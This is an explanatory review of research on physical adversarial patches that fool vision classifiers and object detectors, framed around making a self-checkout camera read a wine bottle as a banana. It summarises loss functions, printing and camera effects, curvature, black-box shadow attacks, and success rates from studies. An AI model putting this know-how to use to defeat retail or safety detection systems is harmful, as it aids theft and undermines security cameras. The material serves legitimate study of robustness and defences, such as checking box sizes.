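The sticker positions that caused a wrong identification usually formed one or a few clusters on the face. Covering an arbitrary piece of skin was not enough, which suggests that the effect is more than occlusion. The clustering also means that a person can apply the sticker slightly off target. In videos of people turning their heads, real stickers produced a wrong identity in 82.29% to 98.46% of frames. When the program did not account for the curve of the face while choosing the position, the range fell to 33.33% to 59.78%.

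Wei and colleagues report much higher success with stickers than with computed patterns on hats and glasses, but the comparison is uneven. The patterns had to transfer from another model, while the stickers were adjusted through repeated queries to the model under attack.

Their test on clothes is closer to retail. An image search system had to find other pictures of the same garment among 11,735 items. The sticker reduced the share of pictures for which the top result was correct from 64.2% to 6.8%. When the sticker was on a pair of jeans, for example, the system returned jackets. On road signs, the attack fooled a YOLO detector on 83.5% of images. In a physical demonstration, the detector labelled a 100 km/h limit as 40 or 30. These results show that an ordinary sticker can disrupt recognition of things other than faces, but the team did not choose the wrong result in advance.

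Wei and colleagues call their sticker a kind of adversarial patch. It is a borderline case under the definition used here, because the attack computes only the sticker's placement. Guesmi and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that optimises both position and pattern.

### Dots on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, left the object alone and put a transparent sticker with six small printed dots over the camera lens. A dot so close to the lens is out of focus and appears in the picture as a faint, blurry spot. At each pixel, the result is

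new colour = (1 − α) * original colour + α * dot colour

where α is the strength of the dot at that point. For an opaque patch, α is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. For a dot it stays well below 1 and fades towards the edge. If α is 0.3, a pixel with a red value of 0.3 under a dot with a red value of 0.9 becomes 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the original still shows through.

The team first printed single dots and photographed the same scene with and without them, to learn which spots a real printer and lens could produce. Their program then chose the dots one at a time. For each dot, it tried ten colours at every position on a 45 by 45 grid, a total of 20,250 combinations, and kept the one that best moved the scores from the true class towards the target class. It repeated this until the results stopped improving, then used gradients to fine-tune the positions. This was a white-box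 attack on the ResNet-50 classifier.

Li and colleagues then filmed real objects through the printed stickers from different angles and distances. Each row of the table covers 1,000 video frames.

| Object | Target class | Correct label | Target label | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
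| Street sign | envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

Unusual angles alone can make a classifier fail, so the column for the target label matters most. A blurry lens might well make the classifier mislabel a coffee mug, but it would be unlikely to produce "candle" in 427 frames. In a separate test on ordinary pictures of keyboards without the dots, 0% were labelled "mouse". However, neighbouring video frames are similar, so 1,000 frames amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. The results also cover only three kinds of object.

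The dots are computed against a model and mean nothing to a person, much like an adversarial patch. But they tint the picture instead of replacing one area of it, and they stay in view whatever product is in front of the camera. The attacker must reach the lens, and the sticker affects every later customer too. If it made the system read every bottle of wine as a banana, staff would probably notice. Wei and colleagues mention a translucent lens patch that made a detector miss stop signs while it still identified other objects, so a lens attack can be selective.

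### Three questions that separate the cases

A sticker is a patch only if somebody computed its pattern against a model and the pattern is visible and confined to one area of the picture.

Stickers also differ in whether their effect depends on a meaning that people recognise. This can be tested by changing the details and keeping the meaning, as Lu and colleagues did with fonts and blurring. A word keeps most of its effect under such changes. Appearance alone is not a reliable guide, since Brown and colleagues disguised a working patch with a peace sign.

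The last question is whether the sticker works on many objects. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use it on a real bottle, but a pattern fitted to one picture is still a patch.

| Sticker | Computed against a model? | Depends on a meaning people recognise? | Works on many objects? | Adversarial patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or random noise | no | no | yes, but without a chosen label | no |
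| Photograph of a banana | no | yes | probably | no |
| Swapped barcode | no | no, a scanner decodes it | yes | no |
| The word "banana" | no | yes | yes, if the model connects words and pictures | no |
| Ordinary sticker in a computed place | only position and angle | probably not | no, each object needs a new search | borderline |
| Dots on the lens | yes | no | yes, within one class of object | no, but closely related |
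| Computed pattern on or beside the product | yes | no | some do, others fit one picture | yes |

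## Three things a patch can do to a detector: change a label, hide a product, invent a product

The toaster patch changed the single label that a classifier gives to a whole picture. An object detector reports a list of boxes, each with its own label, and a patch can corrupt that list in three ways. In an altering attack, the box around the bottle stays but its label changes from "wine" to "banana". In a hiding attack, the detector no longer reports the bottle. In a creating attack, it reports a banana where there is none.

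In a shop that charges by the detector's labels, a patch that changes the detector's label for a bottle from "wine" to "banana" lets the shopper pay the price of a banana. If the patch hides the bottle, the shopper pays nothing for it. If it invents a banana, the shopper pays for the wine and for a banana that doesn't exist. Making the system misread wine as a banana therefore requires the first kind of attack, with "banana" as the target class.

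A patch could also hide the bottle and create a banana in the same spot. The bill would be the same as if the patch had changed the label from wine to banana, but the banana's bounding box would probably fit the sticker rather than the bottle.

### One goal, several names

Na and colleagues call these three effects "altering", "hiding" and "creating". Other researchers use different names, and "creation" has two meanings. Hofman and colleagues use it for a changed label in an otherwise correct box. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), it means using a sticker to make a detector report stop signs that don't exist. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses a third set of names.

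| Source | Changed label | Missed object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | altering | hiding | creating |
| Hofman and colleagues | creation | disappearance | illusion |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | not included | disappearance | creation |
| *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* | object-mislabeling | object-vanishing | object-fabrication |

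So a success rate for "creation" in one paper may have to be compared with one for "altering" in another. Hofman and colleagues tested altering, since they required the label to change while the detector still reported a box and the box did not change much. In their digital test with "Banana" and "Apple" as targets, 95% of the samples met these conditions when the attacker had full access to the model.

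Error counts can also fail to distinguish the three attacks. A bottle labelled "banana" counts as two errors, a missed bottle and a false banana. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) therefore treats a rise in false detections as a sign of either altering or creating, and a rise in misses as a sign of either altering or hiding. Many papers report only mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that is high if the detector finds the right objects, labels them correctly and draws accurate boxes. All three attacks can lower it, so a fall in mAP doesn't show that the detector labelled any bottle "banana".

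### Why a patch made for a classifier can fail

In late 2017, it was unclear whether a printed pattern could fool a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on stop signs that another team had designed to fool a classifier. Both detectors still recognised the signs. The other team had cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it, whereas a detector has to find its own box and doesn't place it very precisely. A pattern would have to work for many slightly different boxes, and the paper found no evidence that such patterns existed.

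In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found the same weakness in the toaster patch. When they pasted it into a picture with several objects, Faster R-CNN still recognised all of them. They note that this detector generates about 20,000 regions for classification. A patch aimed at a classifier has to change only one label, the one for the whole picture. A detector labels each region separately, so the patch may change the label of the region it fills without affecting the label of the bottle beside it.

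Their own patch attacked the boxes and the labels together. For the search, they defined the correct output as one box exactly around the patch, labelled with the target class. The program then changed the patch's colours to bring the detector's output closer to this. They wanted the detector to ignore everything else in the picture.

A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of the picture, with "tv" as the target class, lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 0.98%. The test pictures came from Pascal VOC, a public collection with 20 classes of object. In the paper's examples, the detector reported a television where the patch was and nothing else. By the definitions above, the patch created one object and hid the others, because no existing object received a new label. Liu and colleagues measured success by mAP, so their results don't show how often the target label appeared.

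The patch's effect depended heavily on the target class. After the same number of search steps, the detector's mAP was 0.38% with a "cow" patch, 24.72% with a "bike" patch and 33.50% with a "boat" patch. The "bike" patch produced the intended label well before the search ended, but the detector never placed the box accurately.

DPatch also had a flaw that matters for printed patches. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that the program never clipped the colours to the valid range, so the patched images did not correspond to real pictures. When they repeated the method on YOLOv3, unclipped patches in a fixed corner lowered its mAP from 55.4% to 9.21%. Patches with valid colours and varying position, angle, size and brightness lowered it only to 39.6%.

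Lee and Kolter suspect that once the detector recognised the patch as the target object, there was little to gain from suppressing the other boxes. The detector often reported the patch with high confidence alongside everything else. In a shop, the customer would be charged for a banana and also for the wine at its correct price.

Their alternative had no target class and instead increased the detector's error on the real objects. Under the same varied conditions, it lowered mAP to 13.8%. Printed on ordinary paper and shown to a webcam, the patch hid objects that it didn't touch, though it had less effect on distant ones. The paper gives no success rate for the printed version. A patch like this could remove several products from the bill at once, but it could not make the detector label any of them as a chosen cheaper product.

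### An early success with a changed label

Two months before DPatch, *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) had already changed the label of a printed object, using patterned stop signs to attack Faster R-CNN. Several of the detector's proposed regions can cover the same sign, and if even one keeps the label "stop sign" with high confidence, the attack may fail. At each step of the search for a pattern, the program therefore ran the detector's first stage to propose regions, held those regions fixed, and changed the pattern to bring all of their labels closer to the target class.

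The team photographed each printed sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The detector labeled the sign targeting "person" as a person in 13 photographs (87%). It labeled the sign targeting "sports ball" as a sports ball in only 6 (40%), and as a cake in 8 of the other 9. The patterns could change the entire red area of the sign, a larger share of the object than most stickers would cover.

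They also filmed the signs from a moving car. In 405 frames, the detector labelled the "person" sign as a person 190 times and as a stop sign once. In the other 214, it did not detect the sign. The "sports ball" sign also went undetected in most of its frames. The pattern almost always removed the correct label, but often failed to replace it with the intended one.

### The three attacks in the mock shop

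Na and colleagues ran all three attacks on shop goods with the same detectors, which makes their study the best available comparison. They trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on each of two sets of pictures, one with 21 kinds of snack and the other with 10 kinds of fruit. Without patches, every detector had an mAP above 99%.

To hide a product or change its label, the program pasted the patch at a random position inside the product's box. To invent a product, it placed one patch in each picture, where it could land on a product or on the background. It also varied the angle, brightness and contrast.

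Each attack has its own loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible. For a hiding attack, the loss is

objectness * highest class score

taken from the candidate box where this product is largest. A bottle with an objectness of 0.9 and a wine score of 0.9 starts at 0.81, and the search pushes that towards 0. Na and colleagues also tried minimising only one of the two factors. Objectness alone worked well on YOLOv5 and class scores alone worked well on Faster R-CNN, but using both gave the best results on each.

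For a creating attack, the loss is

1 − (objectness * target score)

taken from the candidate box where the product in brackets is largest. This time both factors have to rise. A patch of background with an objectness of 0.1 and a banana score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.99. If the patch raises them to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.28 and the detector reports a banana.

For an altering attack, the loss is

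(highest other score) + 2 * (1 − target score)

This formula leaves out objectness because the box should stay as it is. The first term lowers the score of wine, or of whichever other class scores highest. The second term raises the score of banana. Na and colleagues doubled the second term because they found it hard to raise a target score from near zero to above the detection threshold.

The table shows three cases in which wine has the highest other score. The last column assumes an objectness of 0.9 and a threshold of 25%. YOLOv5 scores each class separately, so its scores don't have to add up to 1 as the classifier's do.

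| Wine score | Banana score | Altering loss | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 + 2 * 0.99 = 2.88 | wine, confidence 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 + 2 * 0.95 = 2.00 | nothing, since the best confidence is 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 2 * 0.30 = 0.80 | banana, confidence 0.63 |

Between the first case and the second, the loss falls by 0.88, and 0.80 of that comes from the lower wine score. Despite this large drop, the patch has only made the bottle disappear from the detector's output. Almost all of the remaining loss, 1.9 out of 2.0, comes from the missing banana score. If the search gets stuck at this point, the result is an unintended hiding patch.

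### A small gain from colour

The full formulas also contain terms that keep the pattern smooth and its colours printable. For creating and altering attacks, Na and colleagues added their own term, based on the idea that a shopper knows what the target product looks like. They had computed altering patches for all 21 snacks and noticed that the patterns drifted towards the target product's colours, whatever the starting colours. Searches that began near the target's average colour settled after about 86 rounds, compared with 127 from random colours and 140 from plain grey, but the resulting patches were no more successful.

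Among these patches, similarity in colour correlated only weakly with a higher success rate. The best measure of similarity had a correlation of 0.284 with success, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This rose to 0.401 among patches that succeeded more than 10% of the time.

The new term compares histograms of how often each colour value occurs in the patch and in a photograph of the target product. For each value, it squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by their sum. If a certain yellow makes up 30% of the banana photograph and 10% of the patch, that adds (0.3 − 0.1)² / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1 to the loss. A patch aimed at "banana" would therefore tend to turn yellow.

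In tests on YOLOv5, adding the term raised the success rate of altering attacks on snacks from 16.5% to at most 18.0%, and that of creating attacks on fruit from 44.0% to at most 48.0%. These differences are small and may partly be due to chance. Knowing what a banana looks like gives an attacker little advantage on its own.

### Digital results

The next table shows the share of objects for which patches pasted into the test pictures succeeded. The patch columns are for searches that started from plain grey, and the noise columns are for random noise covering the same kind of area.

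| Goods and detector | Hiding, noise | Hiding, patch | Creating, noise | Creating, patch | Altering, noise | Altering, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, YOLOv5 | 33.6% | 91.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Snacks, Faster R-CNN | 65.7% | 73.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Fruit, YOLOv5 | 39.4% | 95.1% | 0.6% | 44.6% | 0.8% | 23.4% |
| Fruit, Faster R-CNN | 70.4% | 92.2% | 2.0% | 47.3% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

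Hiding was the easiest of the three in every case, partly because the patch covers some of the product. On Faster R-CNN with snacks, noise alone hid 65.7% of the objects, and the computed pattern added only 8 percentage points. The pattern mattered more for changing a label. Noise almost never made the detector read a product as the chosen one, so nearly all of the 17.6% success rate for snacks on YOLOv5 comes from the pattern.

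On Faster R-CNN with fruit, the altering patch did no better than noise at producing the target label. As with the stop signs, it still made the detector less accurate. The mAP fell to 10.5%, compared with 26.7% under noise.

Na and colleagues also measured how closely the reported boxes matched the correct size and position. When a creating patch lay on top of a product, the box was often about as large as the product. When the patch lay on the background, the box was only about as large as the patch. The researchers suggest checking box sizes as a possible defence, since software could flag an invented banana the size of a small sticker.

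### Printed patches on a shelf

For the physical test, the team set up a shelf with a webcam above real snacks and realistic models of fruit. They printed the patches and ran YOLOv5 on the video. Each trial lasted 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds at the camera's full rate. They chose five products at random from each set, and five target classes for the creating and altering attacks.

As a control, they put printed noise on one snack and one fruit. The detector labeled the snack correctly in all but 4 of the 150 frames and the fruit in all but 2. Covering part of a product therefore did far less harm than in the digital test, although this control involved only two products.

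The printed patches hid snacks in an average of 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%. Patches meant to invent a product succeeded in 24.0% of frames with the snack detector and 44.6% with the fruit detector. Patches meant to change a label succeeded in 10.1% and 10.2%, respectively.

The hiding figures are similar to older results for stop signs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, two rectangular stickers on a stop sign hid it from YOLOv2 in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). Researchers are still working on hiding. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) aims to suppress detections, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) aims to make detectors miss people. There is much less evidence on changing labels.

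Some target classes succeeded with several products and others hardly at all, so the 10% average doesn't mean that each altering patch worked in about 15 of its 150 frames. As in the lens sticker tests, neighbouring frames are not independent trials. Where altering failed, YOLOv5 usually reported any product in far fewer frames, so many of these patches partly hid the product. In other failures, YOLOv5 gave the product a wrong label that was not the target.

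On this evidence, a sticker designed to turn one product into another is more likely to make the product vanish from the bill.

### Some targets are much easier than others

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the target class. In the digital tests, the most successful altering patch for a snack target reached 52.6%, on Faster R-CNN, and the best one for a fruit target reached 59.3%, on YOLOv5. Creating attacks reached 79% for one snack and 100% for one fruit. The paper numbers these classes instead of naming them, so there is no separate figure for bananas.

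Within each set of products, the two detectors tended to be weak on the same targets, even though they work differently. This suggests the weakness comes largely from the products and the training pictures. Na and colleagues suspect the cause is non-robust features, the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but they didn't test that explanation.

Differences between targets may also help explain why Hofman and colleagues reached 95% with altering, while Na and colleagues averaged at most 23.4% in their digital tests. Hofman and colleagues used only two targets, both fruit, and most of the objects they attacked were fruit too. Na and colleagues averaged over every target in a set, including the very resistant ones. The two teams also used different detectors, pictures and patch sizes, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed to the gap.

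A shopper who only wants a lower bill could pick any cheap product whose class is easy to attack, but "banana" could be one of the resistant classes. The mock shop also used separate detectors for snacks and fruit. Its label-changing attacks made one snack register as another or one fruit as another, but never a packaged product as a fruit. Making a bottle register as a banana may be harder because their shapes differ so much, but the study offers no evidence either way.

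### Without access to the shop's model

All the results from the mock shop so far assume a white-box attacker. Na and colleagues also computed patches on Faster R-CNN and tested them digitally on YOLOv5. Altering succeeded on 0.4% to 0.5% of snacks and 1.2% to 1.3% of fruit, hardly more than with noise. Even the three most successful targets in each set reached only 1.3% for snacks and 3.0% for fruit. Hiding transferred better, with success rates of 49.7% to 55.7%, though noise alone hid 33.6% of snacks and 39.4% of fruit.

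The team then let the attacker query the shop's detector. In what they call a shadow attack, the attacker repeatedly submits pictures, trains a second detector on the boxes and labels that come back, and computes the patch on that copy. The rate of altering rose to between 4.6% and 5.8% for snacks and between 9.2% and 10.4% for fruit. For the three best targets in each set, it reached 13.6% for snacks and 25.6% for fruit.

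The 25.6% is a best case, because it leaves out the less successful fruit targets. The copy was also a larger version of YOLOv5, the same family as the detector under attack. A real shopper would have to guess which family the shop uses. These patches were only digital, so the rates don't include losses from printing or the camera.

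## What survives printing, light, angle and a curved bottle

A patch that works well when software pastes it into a picture can lose its effect on a real shelf, because the printer, the shop's lighting and the camera lens change its colours or shapes.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on five objects, including a bottle, in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. Like Hofman and colleagues, they work at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu. They computed patches to lower a detector's confidence in the object and pasted them into pictures. They then printed the same patches as stickers, using an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, and photographed them on the real objects from half a metre away. The table shows the detector's confidence in the correct label.

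| Object and detector | No patch | Patch pasted in digitally | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, YOLOv3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Bottle, Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of five objects, YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Average of five objects, Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

These patches were weak even before printing. The team had used a software library's default settings, and the digital versions left the bottle far above a 25% threshold. The test shows that a weak patch can lose almost all of its effect when printed, but a stronger one might not. The toaster patch was computed digitally and still worked on paper, so Biton and colleagues go too far when they conclude that attackers must compute their patches in the physical world. They computed theirs that way, using a projector to shine each new version of the pattern onto the object.

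### What changes between the file and the photograph

Printers can't reproduce every colour in a file. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and scanned it. The median difference from the requested colour was 14.4, on a scale where a difference of 1 is barely noticeable. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid.

Duller colours don't always weaken an attack, though. In simulation, the team compared a pattern limited to the printer's measured colours with one using an idealised palette. The printable pattern clearly did better against three of six ordinary segmentation models, and worse against two of four detectors. A search limited to printable colours from the start can apparently find other patterns that work.

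The camera changes the colours again because it adjusts its exposure and colour balance to the scene, and its sensor adds random noise. Biton and colleagues found that 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of the printed one. That count includes even the smallest differences, and 78.26% of pixels also changed between two photographs of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart. But on a scale from 0 to 255, the largest difference in a picture averaged 221 for the printed patches, compared with 75 for the repeated photographs.

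Glare can erase part of a pattern. Where a glossy sticker reflects a lamp towards the camera, the image is white regardless of the ink. On an upright bottle, the reflection often forms a vertical stripe.

Distance removes fine detail, because each camera pixel records the average colour of a small area. The number of printed dots that fall within the width of one camera pixel is

dots across the patch * width covered by one camera pixel / width of the patch

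If a sticker 50 mm wide has 200 dots across and each camera pixel covers 1 mm of the bottle, each pixel averages a block of 4 by 4 dots. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that physical attacks on detectors need large changes so that the camera can capture them. Movement blurs the pattern further. If a hand moves the bottle at half a metre per second, the sticker travels 10 mm, a fifth of its own width, during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second.

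### Preparing a pattern for the camera

Attackers have three standard ways to prepare for these changes, and they often combine them.

The most important is expectation over transformation, the averaging behind the toaster patch, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. With "banana" as the target class, their program looks for the altered picture or surface x' that maximises

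average over t of [log Pr(banana | t(x')) − λ * d(t(x'), t(x))]

Here t is one random combination of changes, such as a rotation, dimmer light and a colour error. The distance d measures how different the altered version looks from the original x, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. A patch doesn't need to be as inconspicuous, so its maker can leave out the distance term.

For example, one pattern might give a banana score of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side. The average logarithm of its scores is (−0.01 − 4.61) / 2 = −2.31. Another pattern might score 0.6 from both angles, for an average of −0.51. The method selects the second pattern because its average is higher, even though the first scores higher from the front.

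Athalye and colleagues tested this with a plastic turtle and a baseball, both made on a colour 3D printer. They randomly chose "rifle" as the target class for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The simulation included any rotation, changes in brightness from half to double, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and camera noise. The team then photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints and ran the photographs through the classifier Inception-v3.

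| Object | Target class | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier always recognised unaltered copies of the objects. When it didn't give an altered object the target label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" for the turtle. A patch aimed at "banana" might likewise produce the label for another fruit.

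This is strong evidence that a chosen wrong label can survive manufacture, light and changes of angle. But the pattern covered the whole surface, so some of it always faced the camera. The attack was also white-box, and the classifier had only one object to label. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range, and a wider range generally requires a stronger change to the object, so robust patterns tend to be conspicuous. Chen and colleagues concede that a person would probably notice their altered stop signs.

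The second measure, the non-printability score, deals with colour. It dates from an attack on face recognition with printed glasses. A simple form is

average over pixels of (distance to the nearest printable colour)

Suppose the pattern contains a bright yellow with red, green and blue values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and the nearest colour the printer can produce is 0.85, 0.75 and 0.15. The distance between them is √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.26. The search adds the score to the number it minimises, which pulls the pattern towards printable colours. According to Shrestha and colleagues, researchers usually take those colours from a fixed list instead of measuring their own printer, so a good score doesn't guarantee an accurate print.

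The third measure, total variation, penalises fine detail. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

sum over pixels of |right neighbour − pixel| + |lower neighbour − pixel|

Smooth patterns, which have low total variation, work from further away. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. From twice the distance, a camera might average each pair of pixels. The first row would become 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey, while the second would become 0, 1 and keep its contrast.

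### The geometry of a bottle

None of these measures accounts for the curve of a bottle unless the attacker simulates it. A typical wine bottle is about 75 mm in diameter, so its radius is 37.5 mm. A sticker 50 mm wide covers an angle of 50 / 37.5 = 1.33 radians, or about 76 degrees. Seen from the front by a distant camera at the same height, its apparent width is

75 * sin(38.2°) = 46 mm

The curve costs only 4 mm. If the bottle turns by 45 degrees, however, one edge of the sticker lies 6.8 degrees from the direction of the camera and the other 83.2 degrees. The apparent width falls to

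37.5 * (sin(83.2°) − sin(6.8°)) = 33 mm

At 90 degrees a surface disappears from view, so the far edge is now almost out of sight. A flat sticker turned by 45 degrees would look 35 mm wide, nearly the same as the curved one, but it would shrink evenly, whereas the curved sticker shrinks most near the far edge. The next table gives the apparent widths, in millimetres, of five vertical strips of the sticker, each 10 mm wide on the bottle.

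| Strip | Bottle, from the front | Bottle, turned by 45° | Flat card, turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the camera after the turn) | 8.6 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

After the turn, the first strip looks almost four times as wide as the last, although they are equally wide on the bottle. At one camera pixel per millimetre, strip 5 is only two or three pixels wide. A simulation that only rotates and tilts a flat patch never produces this distortion, so the search doesn't account for it. The simulation also never hides part of the pattern behind the bottle, which happens once the bottle has turned by more than 52 degrees.

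A bottle in a cart may face any direction. If every rotation is equally likely, a single distant camera has a full view of this sticker 29% of the time and no view of it another 29%. Many shop cameras also look down at the cart. From 60 degrees above the horizontal, a sticker 50 mm tall looks only 25 mm tall, and its straight rows look curved.

A narrower sticker would suffer less from the curve, but it would also have fewer pixels with which to outweigh the bottle.

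### Tests on curved and flexible surfaces

Attackers can include the bottle's shape in the simulation. Wei and colleagues found that their stickers for faces did much worse when the program ignored the face's curve. Shrestha and colleagues also mention an attack with printed clothing that modelled how cloth deforms, so that the pattern would still work when the wearer moved. A bottle is easier to model because its shape is fixed.

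The best comparison of flat and solid objects comes from a robotics paper, *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked a network that uses a wrist camera to steer a robot's gripper towards a can of soup. They computed one pattern for a flat surface and another for the whole surface of a mustard bottle, using otherwise the same method. An attack succeeded if the robot went to the patterned object instead of the soup.

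In simulation, the flat patch succeeded in 73.0% of runs when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight on, 31.0% at 40 to 50 degrees and 10.6% at 70 to 90 degrees. The patterned bottle succeeded in 78.0%, 60.0% and 34.2% of runs at the same angles. The steering network has no product labels, so these percentages don't apply to a checkout, but success would probably still fall with angle there. The bottle did better because its pattern covered all sides. A thief would have to wrap the whole wine bottle to get the same advantage, and staff would be more likely to notice.

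### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017, YOLO and Faster R-CNN recognised adversarial stop signs about as well as ordinary ones, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The adversarial signs were either full-size posters that resembled a faded stop sign or real signs with stickers at particular places.

In that paper, the critics blamed the way the signs' designers had cropped their pictures. Cropping each sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes distant and near signs look much alike, so the test hardly shows whether a pattern survives changes of distance and angle. An attacker may also need to change fewer pixels at such a low resolution. The critics thought a pattern would more likely fool a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) also reports that Faster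 R-CNN reliably detected the signs.

In December 2017, the signs' designers, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, replied with *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, which presented new stickers computed for YOLO. With these stickers on the sign, YOLO detected it only once the camera was about a metre away. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) gave the full account. In early trials, patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the program placed the sign at a new random position and rotation in each round. It lowered the highest stop-sign score that any box in the picture received, and used both the non-printability score and total variation.

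The team filmed a poster and a pair of rectangular stickers while approaching them from about nine metres away. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. Each test had 209 to 249 frames.

| Design | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

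The patterns were generated using YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN figures show how well they transfer to a different detector. Every design did worse outdoors, and the stickers often stopped working when they began to leave the camera's view. The paper doesn't report how often the detectors miss an ordinary sign filmed in the same way, and the critics had found that YOLO misses small signs more often anyway. Some of the misses may therefore be unrelated to the pattern.

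The critics were right about the first signs, but their wider doubt didn't last long. These results only concern hiding objects from a detector, and the 2018 paper leaves changing a detected object's label to future work. The sign that Chen and colleagues got detected as a "person" is still the better precedent for getting a bottle recognized as a banana.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less expertise than computing a sticker. The same applies to hiding a bottle of wine from a shop camera, but a bag over the bottle will not make a detector report a banana.

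### A patch beside the object

An attacker could avoid the curve by putting the pattern on a flat card next to the bottle. The 2019 patch by Lee and Kolter affected objects it didn't touch, but only by preventing the system from detecting them.

Their simulation turned the patch by up to 10 degrees in its own plane, tilted it by up to 5 degrees, and varied its brightness from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original. Those tilts are tiny compared with a bottle that turns by 45 degrees. The patch was large, at 80 to 120 pixels wide in a picture 416 pixels wide. In front of a webcam, the printed patch suppressed detection of moving objects as long as the patch stayed still. When the team moved it to the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress detection of distant objects, and it failed against objects that the detector recognised with enough confidence.

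A card in a shopping cart would have to stay in view, facing the camera, while the customer adds the bottle. It would also have to change the system's label for the bottle from a distance, which Lee and Kolter did not attempt.

### How large the gap is now

Recent experiments differ on how much effectiveness a patch loses in the real world. Lee and colleagues reported some of the smaller losses. In one setting, their patterned cylinder attracted the robot in 76.2% of simulated runs and 73.3% of real ones. In another, it did so in 75.4% of simulated runs and 53.3% of real ones. Each real-world figure comes from only 30 trials, so the difference between 76.2% and 73.3% means little. The simulation varied the lighting, and the patterns covered the whole object.

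Shrestha and colleagues found no effect when they put printed patterns on model cars and photographed them from above, but their test was too small to rule one out. Zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3% (the 95% confidence limit for 21 trials), and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches did not work as intended in any frame of drone video. Both tests used views from high above, where a patch is small in the picture, whereas a shop camera is much closer to the goods.

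*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), by contrast, claims high success rates after printing and in real scenes. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a clear gap between simulated and physical attacks on robots and attributes it partly to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion in real video. Na and colleagues' printed patches changed the label as intended in only about 10% of frames in the mock shop, even without the blur and rotation of a hand-held bottle.

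In 2025, researchers designed simple black-and-white stickers intended to make recognition models misread any street sign, with the same stickers in the same place on every sign. They reported high success rates, but they tested the stickers only by adding them to Street View pictures with software. The pictures show real streets in real light, and using only black and white avoids most of a printer's colour errors. However, the researchers didn't test the effects of printing the stickers, light reflecting off them, or photographing them with a camera.

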